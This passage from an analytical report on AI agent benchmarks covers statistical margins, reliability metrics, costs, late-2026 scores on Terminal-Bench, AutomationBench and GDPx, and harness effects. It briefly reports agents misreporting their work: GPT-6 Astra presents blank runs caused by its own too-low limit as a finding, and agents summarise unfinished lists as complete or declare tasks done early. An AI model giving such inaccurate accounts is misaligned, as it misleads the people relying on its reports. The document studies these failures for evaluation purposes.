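Only the right-hand term contains n, so repeating runs shrinks that term toward zero but doesn't change the left-hand one. Adding tasks shrinks both. With a single run per task, the sum reduces to s × (1 − s) / N, where s is the overall success rate, so a reader can work out a rough margin of error from just the published score and the number of tasks.

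Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. If each task were run once, the standard error of Kimi's score would be √(0.672 × 0.328 / 66), or 5.8 points. A 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, would run from about 56% to 79%.

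The published scores match three runs per task (133, 129 and 127 successes out of 198), which should narrow the interval a little. To find out how much, it helps to know how the variance divides. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 64.8% ± 3.1, and the margin covers only the variation between runs. That leaderboard's scores match five runs per task. If the margin is a 95% interval, the average of p × (1 − p) is about 0.08, and chance between runs accounts for a little over a third of the variance of a single round. Applied to Kimi's score, this gives the following margins, in percentage points:

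| Runs per task | Margin from runs | Margin from tasks | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the larger one accounts for most of the total. The full uncertainty about an agent's skill with a terminal is three times Snorkel AI's ± 3.1.

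Kimi's two-point lead amounts to four successful runs out of 198. Even for these 66 tasks alone, the margin for a difference between two agents is √2 times the margin from runs, or 5.7 points. By the formula for n, detecting a true two-point difference on this benchmark would take about 50 rounds per agent. If Snorkel AI's total of $4,700 for Opus 5.5 covers five rounds, 50 rounds would cost roughly $47,000 for that one agent.

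More tasks would narrow the margin more, but people have to write them. Bandi and colleagues calculated their intervals for MCP-Atlas by a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 tasks at random from their 1,000, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. A score of 78.2% had a margin of 2.5 points. They also report that each task took an average of 4.6 hours of expert labor, which comes to about 4,600 hours for the full set.

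All these intervals assume that the tasks were drawn at random from some larger body of work, but those in Terminal-Bench were not. Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. Removing easy tasks makes sense if the aim is to tell strong models apart, but it lowers every score, and no interval corrects for that.

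### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents on the same benchmark face the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Treating their scores as independent ignores this overlap in difficulty. A paired comparison accounts for it by calculating the difference between the agents' scores on each task, then estimating the uncertainty of the average difference.

Suppose two agents each attempt the 66 tasks once. Agent A completes 44 and agent B completes 43, so A's success rate is 1.5 percentage points higher.

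| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 37 | 7 |
| **A fails** | 6 | 16 |

Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 16 points on their difference. The 37 tasks that both agents completed and the 16 that neither did don't show which agent is better, so the comparison depends on the other 13, which split 7 to 6. Pairing the results by task reduces the margin to about 11 points at no extra cost, but the lead is still indistinguishable from chance.

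A paired comparison can also be used to work out how large a lead must be to be convincing. If two agents were equally good, each task that only one of them solves would be equally likely to favor either. Five such tasks would all favor the same agent 6.25% of the time by chance, and six would do so about 3.1% of the time. So with one run per task, the smallest lead that can meet the usual 5% standard is six tasks, or 9 points on this benchmark, and a six-task lead is enough only if the weaker agent solves no task that the stronger one fails. Averaging several runs per task gives finer differences and can make a smaller lead detectable. A paired comparison needs results for each task, so it can't be done from a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

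Repeating the runs can show whether the 7-to-6 split came from the agents' different strengths or from luck. If A keeps winning the same seven tasks and B the same six, each is better at certain kinds of work, and a benchmark with a different mix of tasks might reverse their order. If the winners change from round to round, the split was luck. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same distinction and recommends dividing the variance into components to test whether an apparent difference between agents comes from how particular agents perform on particular tasks.

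### Princeton's measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took the question of repeated runs further. They work at Princeton University and borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which an average success rate would never be enough to certify a system. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (They left out the other 24 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys.) Their twelve metrics fall under four headings:

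| | How Rabanser and colleagues measured it | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task and compare the outcomes, the actions and the resources used | Low; agents choose similar kinds of action but in varying order, and costs swing widely |
| Robustness | Make tools fail with a probability of 20%, change data formats, or reword the instruction, then compare the success rate with the normal one | Most agents cope well with failures and new formats; rewording still hurts some of them |
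| Predictability | Ask the agent after each run how confident it is, then compare its answer with the outcome | Confidence matches the average success rate better than it used to, but often fails to separate good runs from bad ones |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate their severity | Fewer violations in new models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common kind |

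The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists agents with success rates from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87.

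That contrast is partly due to how the score is calculated. The agent with the lowest reliability already scores 0.92 for robustness and the one with the highest scores 0.94, so a third of the average hardly varies. Predictability differs much more, from 0.43 to 0.84 for the same two agents. For each task, Princeton calculates outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. This is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so an agent that can't do any of the tasks gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. An earlier version mistakenly gave every mixed result a 0.

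Princeton's results *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* all show the effect. Their figures match three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. Assuming three runs, a reader can work backward from the figures to the individual tasks.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with the same outcome three times | Tasks completed three times |
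|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 | 18 or 19 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, outcome consistency rose by the equivalent of one task, while pass^3 rose from about half the tasks to about 70%. A customer would surely call the rise in pass^3 a gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues keep accuracy out of their measure because two agents with the same success rate can differ in the way described at the start of this section, and a measure that rises with accuracy can't isolate that difference. Both measures are useful, but the claim that reliability has barely improved holds for their definition and not for pass^k, at least on these tasks. The sample of 26 tasks is also too small to say much about small changes in either measure.

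Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the Princeton work. They used one harness per benchmark, relied on a model to judge safety, and set the temperature to 0 where they could. The temperature setting may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The study's most practical finding may be that rewording a request can change whether an agent succeeds. An agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" would pass a benchmark that used only the first phrase.

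### What does a success cost?

A success rate also leaves out what the runs cost. The simplest correction is to report the cost per success, the total spent on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) allows a fairly clean comparison because it ran every model in the same harness. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

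| Model | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.64% | $0.50 | $0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.27% | $1.34 | $1.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.77% | $1.02 | $1.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | $3.07 | $3.61 |

The success rates are consistent with three runs of each of the 89 tasks. If so, first and second place differ by one run out of 267, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one model over the other. The costs differ by a factor of six, which is far more than chance could explain and probably matters more to a buyer. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both at 58.2%, with total costs of about $3,300 and $600 respectively.

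Cost per success can mislead when success rates are far apart. GPT-6 Luna completed 16.4% of the runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for about $100 in total, so each success cost less than a tenth as much as one by Opus 5.5. But its successes are presumably concentrated in the easier tasks, and retrying won't help with tasks it cannot do. The measure also includes only the money spent on a failed run, not the damage the run causes, such as a refund to the wrong customer, which costs the shop much more than the tokens.

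Prices change, so some testers count steps or time instead. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026) reports that the best agent in its original tests completed 38.6% of the tasks with an average of 20.2 turns of tool calls. However, which agent is more efficient can depend on whether one counts steps or tokens. On version 3.0 of its benchmark, Terminal-Bench measured nearly equal success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (34.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (33.8%), but Sol took more actions and used fewer tokens. Time is easier to interpret for someone waiting on the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those times come from simulations by OpenAI, the model's own developer.

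None of these totals separates necessary calls from wasted ones. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tries to separate them, using 191 long tasks and a fixed set of 27 tools. It records every call and credits those that obtained evidence the task required, along with earlier calls that helped make those possible. In the refund task, reading the policy would earn credit even though it changes nothing in the database, but looking up the same order again presumably would not.

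## How well do agents use tools at the end of 2026?

The best agents score between 50% and 70% on most current tool-use benchmarks and close to 90% on several older ones. Google's Gemini 4 models lead on business applications, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on simulated workdays, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on long professional projects.

### The newest scores

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects. The company compared Astra with other models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, and Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points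 at one-twentieth of the cost. In September, OpenAI had reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. If the test has not changed since, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59%.

OpenAI also says that Astra's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal assignments, was more than double Fable 5.2's. That is hard to interpret without the two rates, since a model can double a pass rate of 5% by completing one more task in 20. On the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) that Astra was scoring slightly below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

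Both descriptions could be accurate, because the order of the models changes from test to test. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched on November 1, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9%. The order is different on ORGWorld, which simulates nine-hour workdays in an organization with its own rules. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%.

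| Benchmark and version | Leading scores | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set, partial credit | GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 70.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% | September | OpenAI |
| ORGWorld | Claude Fable 5.2 69.6%, Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4% | December | EconoTimes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% | November or December | Artificial Analysis |
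| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra about 64.5%, GPT-6 Astra 59.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 about 59% | November | Newsroom America, OpenAI |
| AutomationBench 1.0.6, strict | Gemini 4 Carbon about 50% (estimate explained below) | November | Zapier |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% | November | Kan and colleagues |

The percentages in this table don't all measure the same thing. OSWorld 2.0 gives credit for partly finished tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% does not mean that it finished 72.6% of them. The version in the table, dated August 8, leaves out every task that needs the internet. The OSWorld 2.0 team tested Opus 5, and OpenAI tested its own models. The results are from September, before the release of Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2.

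Some scores combine the work of two models. Anthropic and OpenAI run safety classifiers, programs that block requests flagged as dangerous, and when a classifier stops a model partway through a task, a fallback model may take over. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, but according to Zapier, Opus 5 stepped in on 260 of the 657 tasks, and the resulting successes count toward that score. Opus 5 alone scored 26.9%. OpenAI's September table lists the 31.4% under Fable 5.1, with no note about Opus 5. In the Agents' Last Exam comparison, by contrast, Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback.

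On GDPx, refusals lower the scores of the two leading models. Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the classifiers sometimes intervene. They consider both rankings defensible. A company that wants an agent for biology needs the scores with refusals, because a blocked agent does no work. The ranking without those fields is better for judging how skilled the models are.

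### AutomationBench from April to November

Scores have changed fastest on AutomationBench. When Zapier launched it in April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks. OpenAI's September table gives five later models' scores on AutomationBench and three other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench Science is a separate set of scientific tasks.

| Model | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Agents' Last Exam |
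|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 44.5% | 21.4% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 37.3% | 22.4% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 52.6% | 30.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with Opus 5 on AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 55.8% | 52.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 57.9% | 64.6% | 59.3% |

By mid-November the best result had risen again, to about half of tasks, from one in ten seven months earlier. At that point Zapier listed the top two models in each of the six business areas. Gemini 4 models held ten of the twelve places and Fable 5.2 the other two, though GPT-6.2 had only just come out. The published percentages are consistent with 657 tasks in total: 117 in sales, 120 each in finance and human resources, and 100 in each of the other three areas. On that basis, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 316 tasks outside human resources. It was not among the top two in human resources, so it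 completed at most 44 there. Its overall success rate was therefore between 48% and 55%, counting each area at the model's best effort setting (how much it reasons before acting).

Part of this rise may come from practice on similar tasks. Zapier offers AutomationBench as a training environment as well as a test, and developers can use its partial score as a reward. OpenAI says that it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments, but doesn't name any. An agent can't memorize the answers to the private tasks, but it could get used to the simulated applications and to policies hidden in emails. That would be a real skill, though probably a narrower one than one might infer from the scores. Practice with Zapier's applications can't explain the whole rise, because scores rose about as steeply on Terminal-Bench Science, which uses none of them. GPT-6.2 Astra added another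 9 points on that benchmark in November.

Agents have not improved evenly across areas. In mid-November, the best score was 68% in operations and 64% in marketing, but only 46% in support and 39% in human resources. Gemini 4 Neon has since raised the best score by 4 points in marketing and 5 points in finance, but the best support score has not changed.

### Benchmarks close to their ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when strong agents score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, is saturated. OpenAI reports 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.8% for Opus 5 and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 1.1 points apart on BrowseComp but 23.3 points apart on AutomationBench.

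Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the original service-desk tasks of τ-bench are nearly saturated. Opus 5.5 leads Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 87.6%. Sierra, where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85% on its original tasks. Agents that speak with the customer do much worse at the same kind of work, completing 26% to 38% of tasks under realistic conditions with background noise and interruptions. They often misheard a name or an email address, failed to verify the customer and could not continue.

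A benchmark can stop being useful well before agents score 100%, because some of its tasks have wrong answer keys. Sierra corrected some of the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the latest version of τ-bench after outside audits found errors in the expected actions. Agents also fail some tasks that they can do. On SRE-Bench, which requires working out the logic of a compiled program without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so most of its failed attempts were on tasks it could solve.

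Kan and colleagues also call Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated, which seems premature. The three leading models score too closely to rank, but each fails about a third of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 37.3%. The benchmark can still show whether a future model is clearly better.

The low scores on GDPx leave far more room for improvement. Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the day of its release, 12%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7 points higher before the end of the month. Low scores don't prove that the tasks are good, since impossible tasks and faulty graders also produce failures. Zapier tested for this in AutomationBench by giving models hint sheets, and those models completed most of the tasks. A similar check would make the GDPx scores easier to interpret.

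### What makes the unsolved tasks hard

The number of steps matters less than one might expect. Zapier reports that agents on AutomationBench rarely use all 50 steps allowed. Agents can also keep going for a long time when they get clear feedback. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. A run requires a long series of decisions without help, and GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest setting it won 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%. The controls are the same at both settings, so the agent probably loses at the hardest one because it makes poor choices.

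Longer tasks do have lower success rates when every step has to be right and nothing reveals a mistake. If a simulated workday consisted of 20 independent duties, an agent that handled each one correctly 98.2% of the time would complete about 70% of its workdays, and one that managed 92% would complete only 19%. The 6-point difference on a single duty would look minor on a benchmark of short tasks. This compounding of errors may partly explain the wide spread on ORGWorld.

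Finding the right tool is another obstacle in many workplaces, where agents don't get the list of tools that many benchmarks provide. Sierra's τ-Knowledge, released in March 2026, tests agents on customer support for a simulated financial company with 698 internal documents. Some tools are mentioned only in those documents. To resolve a disputed payment, for example, the agent may have to look up the rules for disputes, block the customer's card, file the claim and grant a provisional credit, all in the right order. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the best result rose to only 40%.

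Zapier's hint sheets helped much more, bringing even small models to about 80% or higher. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the kind of help may explain the difference. The hint sheets named the endpoints, so an agent didn't have to work out what the rules required in a particular case. With Sierra's documents, the agent had to work that out from the rules. In the kettle example, a policy document would state that damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days, while a hint sheet would tell the agent to call `issue_refund` for one item in the customer's last order. Many agents seem to fail at getting from the policy to that instruction.

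Misleading records, such as the similar names and outdated rows in AutomationBench's Meridian task, make this harder. Zapier lists several habits that lead to failure in such tasks. Agents give up when a first search finds nothing, or they assume information is in the obvious place, such as the customer database, when it is in a spreadsheet. Some process only part of a list, then write a summary as if they had finished the list. Zapier found these habits in models from early 2026, and newer models may well have fewer.

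Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and found that agents invent missing details instead of asking for them. The same caution applies to this finding, because the review relies heavily on results from older models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps but asks when the answer could change the outcome. Agents can also ask questions that no user could answer. Willison quotes an early tester, Theo Browne, who told GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later, the model had stopped to ask which of two internal video files one of its helper agents was writing to.

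Other early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements to the model. A benchmark would count most of these loops and early stops as failures, but many benchmarks can't detect useless questions because their agents have nobody to ask.

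Agents seem to be getting better at avoiding harm. OpenAI selected computer tasks that were likely to provoke misbehavior and measured how often each model caused a bad outcome. The rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.5% for Fable 5.1 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was testing its own model, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is large.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

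Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' work. In February, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. The group then made this a regular test. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models received 11 tasks in the October round, covering five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

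In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch scored the results against criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. That is similar to the leading scores on several benchmarks, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

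*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round, which included newer models. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models were tested, and none met the employee standard. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Epoch's tasks required several things that most benchmarks leave out, including that the agent recognize flaws in its own work. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these blank results as an important finding about the models' abilities. All the tool calls had worked, and a grader that checked only for a completed experiment and a written report would have passed Astra's work. A competent researcher would have been suspicious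 of so many missing answers and repeated the experiment with a higher limit.

The agents also had to learn from examples what good work looks like. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphics and produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a designer with the same assignment drew a simple one. Comparing a database with a target state can't show whether an agent followed a rule like "leave out whatever the reader doesn't need". AutomationBench, which checks recorded fields exactly, excludes such work. In the October round, the leading models were better at coding and data analysis, where the assignment was clear, than at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results.

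The test has only 11 tasks and uses one organization's standard. An agent that met the full standard on 24% of such tasks would still fail all 11 about one time in twenty, so failing all of them doesn't prove that the true success rate is close to zero. The average of 65% is also hard to interpret because some criteria are much easier than others. Hong and colleagues observe that models can suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning them into workable experiments.

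Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do, which keeps the average down. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that task in their daily work.

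## How much of a score comes from something other than skill with tools?

Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% in 2026, although the model stayed the same. Anthropic had switched the test harness from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent, as Buntz explains in *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5* (2026). The eight-point gain is more than twice the gap between first and third place on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

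Besides skill, a score can depend on the wording of the tool definitions, mistakes in the tasks, shortcuts that the grader fails to catch, refusals, and limits on memory and processor time.

### What the harness adds or takes away

Terminus-2 runs commands in a terminal session and has to wait for each one to finish. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, this waiting led to 2.7 times as many timeouts as with mini-SWE-agent at the same effort setting. A run that times out usually fails, even if its work was good up to that point.

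The switch also brought Opus 4.8 from nine points behind its main rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to less than one point behind. Both comparisons use GPT-5.5's score of 83.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The harness made little difference to GPT-5.5, which scored 83% in mini-SWE-agent when Anthropic ran the test and 81% when Harbor, the project that maintains the leaderboard, ran the same configuration.

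Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, traced larger gaps between harnesses to slowness. At the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap mostly closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. So the models could do most of these tasks in either harness, but in Terminus-2 they ran out of time.

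A harness can also lose information that the model needs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the model.

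| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Provider Adapter result scored higher than the best Standard result and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. Raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra therefore seems to have mostly needed access to what it had already worked out, although the Standard results alone would suggest that it needs heavy reasoning to play these games.

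Gaps this large are unusual, and many smaller ones are partly due to chance, because most published comparisons use a single run in each harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then repeated runs with nothing changed to measure the variation due to chance. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating a run unchanged. Four of the models also attempted about 445 easier tasks, where eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points, even allowing for uncertainty. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were only 0.2 points apart on average on these tasks.

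The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, but it trailed both other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks. Qwen's responses sometimes hit the output length limit, and OpenCode does not continue a response after that.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open models in three harnesses. Across 642 tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the choice of model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The figure for models is low partly because the three were similarly strong, so it doesn't show that the choice of model matters little in general. In 13 runs, though, the harness accidentally determined the result. In two of the harnesses, the agent and the grader used different copies of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. When the agent rebuilt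 a component with its copy, the grader crashed.

Token use varies more between harnesses than success rate does. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

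These results suggest that a competent harness makes little difference to the success rate unless it interferes with the model, in which case the loss can be very large. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

### One harness for all, or the best one for each?

If every model runs in the same harness, one developer's better engineering can't explain a difference in scores. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for this reason, and also believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games without special help. Leaderboards that let each entrant choose a harness rank the harnesses along with the models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

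But a score in a common harness still depends partly on how closely that harness resembles the one the model was trained with. Developers train models with particular tools and ways of managing long conversations, and a model may do badly without them. In another study that Liu and Han cite, models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost as much as 29 points in a different one.

Testing each model in its best harness comes closer to measuring what customers buy, since a company choosing between Codex and Claude Code will never use ARC Prize's Standard harness. But the score is then for the model and harness together, so a reader can't tell how well the same model would perform in the company's own software. Developers also have an incentive to tune their harnesses to the benchmark.

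ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both a common harness and the developers' own harnesses, which is the best approach for testers who can run both. For those who can run only one, a common harness is probably better for comparing models, and the developers' own harnesses are probably better for comparing products. Sometimes the choice doesn't affect the ranking. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents on AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in a shared harness (Claude Code), in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenCode. Kimi's results were noticeably less consistent from run to run in Claude Code.

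### The same functions behind different tools

The shop in the refund example could replace its four tools with a single one, called `shop`, that takes the action as an argument. The functions would be the same, but the model would have fewer tools to choose from and more to specify in each call. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, measured the effect of such choices. They built simulated MCP servers for nine fields, including smart homes, warehouses and healthcare. Each server's functions came in four versions: 8 to 10 single-purpose tools, four broader tools, two tools (one for reading data and one for changing it), or one tool for everything. The data and the 81 requests stayed the same. Nine small models that can run on a local machine attempted each request three times with each version, 8,748 runs in total.

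| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models did best with four tools. With a single tool, the models often answered without calling it or tried to call tools that didn't exist.

Some of the advantage probably comes from shorter tasks. One request was to prepare a house for the night, which included locking the doors, switching on the cameras and checking a sensor. It took eight calls with single-purpose tools and three with the four broader ones, because a broader tool can carry out several steps at once. Fewer calls leave fewer chances for error, which is useful to developers, but the experiment changed the length of the task as well as the way the tools were presented.

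Paschalides and colleagues also conclude that interface design can outweigh model size, because Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters and the best set of tools, beat GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion and a worse set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama 3.2 also won when both models had the same four tools, by 61% to 44%. GPT-OSS produced so many malformed calls that more than half of its runs ended in an error. The nine models tested are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so it remains an open question whether four tools would also be best for those.

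Tool definitions also change over time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, followed 515 MCP servers through their published versions and found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. To test the effect on agents, they had a language model edit the source code of the tools on 123 servers in up to five rounds. Each round made one kind of change, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description, and the old functions had to keep working. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, again after three rounds, and again after five. A judge model scored each run from 1 to 10.

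GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 after five rounds, a drop of 13.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 14.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6's by only about 5%. Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, while rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing tools made little difference.

In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool's original description allowed the departure point to be a name or a station code, and the agent found all the trains with a single search by city. The edited description added that another tool could look up the code. The agent then looked up the codes and searched between only one station in each city, so it missed the other trains. Its score fell from full marks to 5, although the original search would still have worked.

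The lower scores probably reflect tasks that suited the original tools. A language model wrote the tasks with the original tools in view, and trial runs with those tools helped decide which tasks to keep, so almost any later change could lower the average. Liu and colleagues instead interpret the lower scores as a failure to adapt, which is less likely because both versions of a tool are equally new to an agent that starts every run afresh. In their own check on real servers, agents scored 4% to 12% lower on historical versions than on current ones, which fits the explanation that the tasks suited the original tools.

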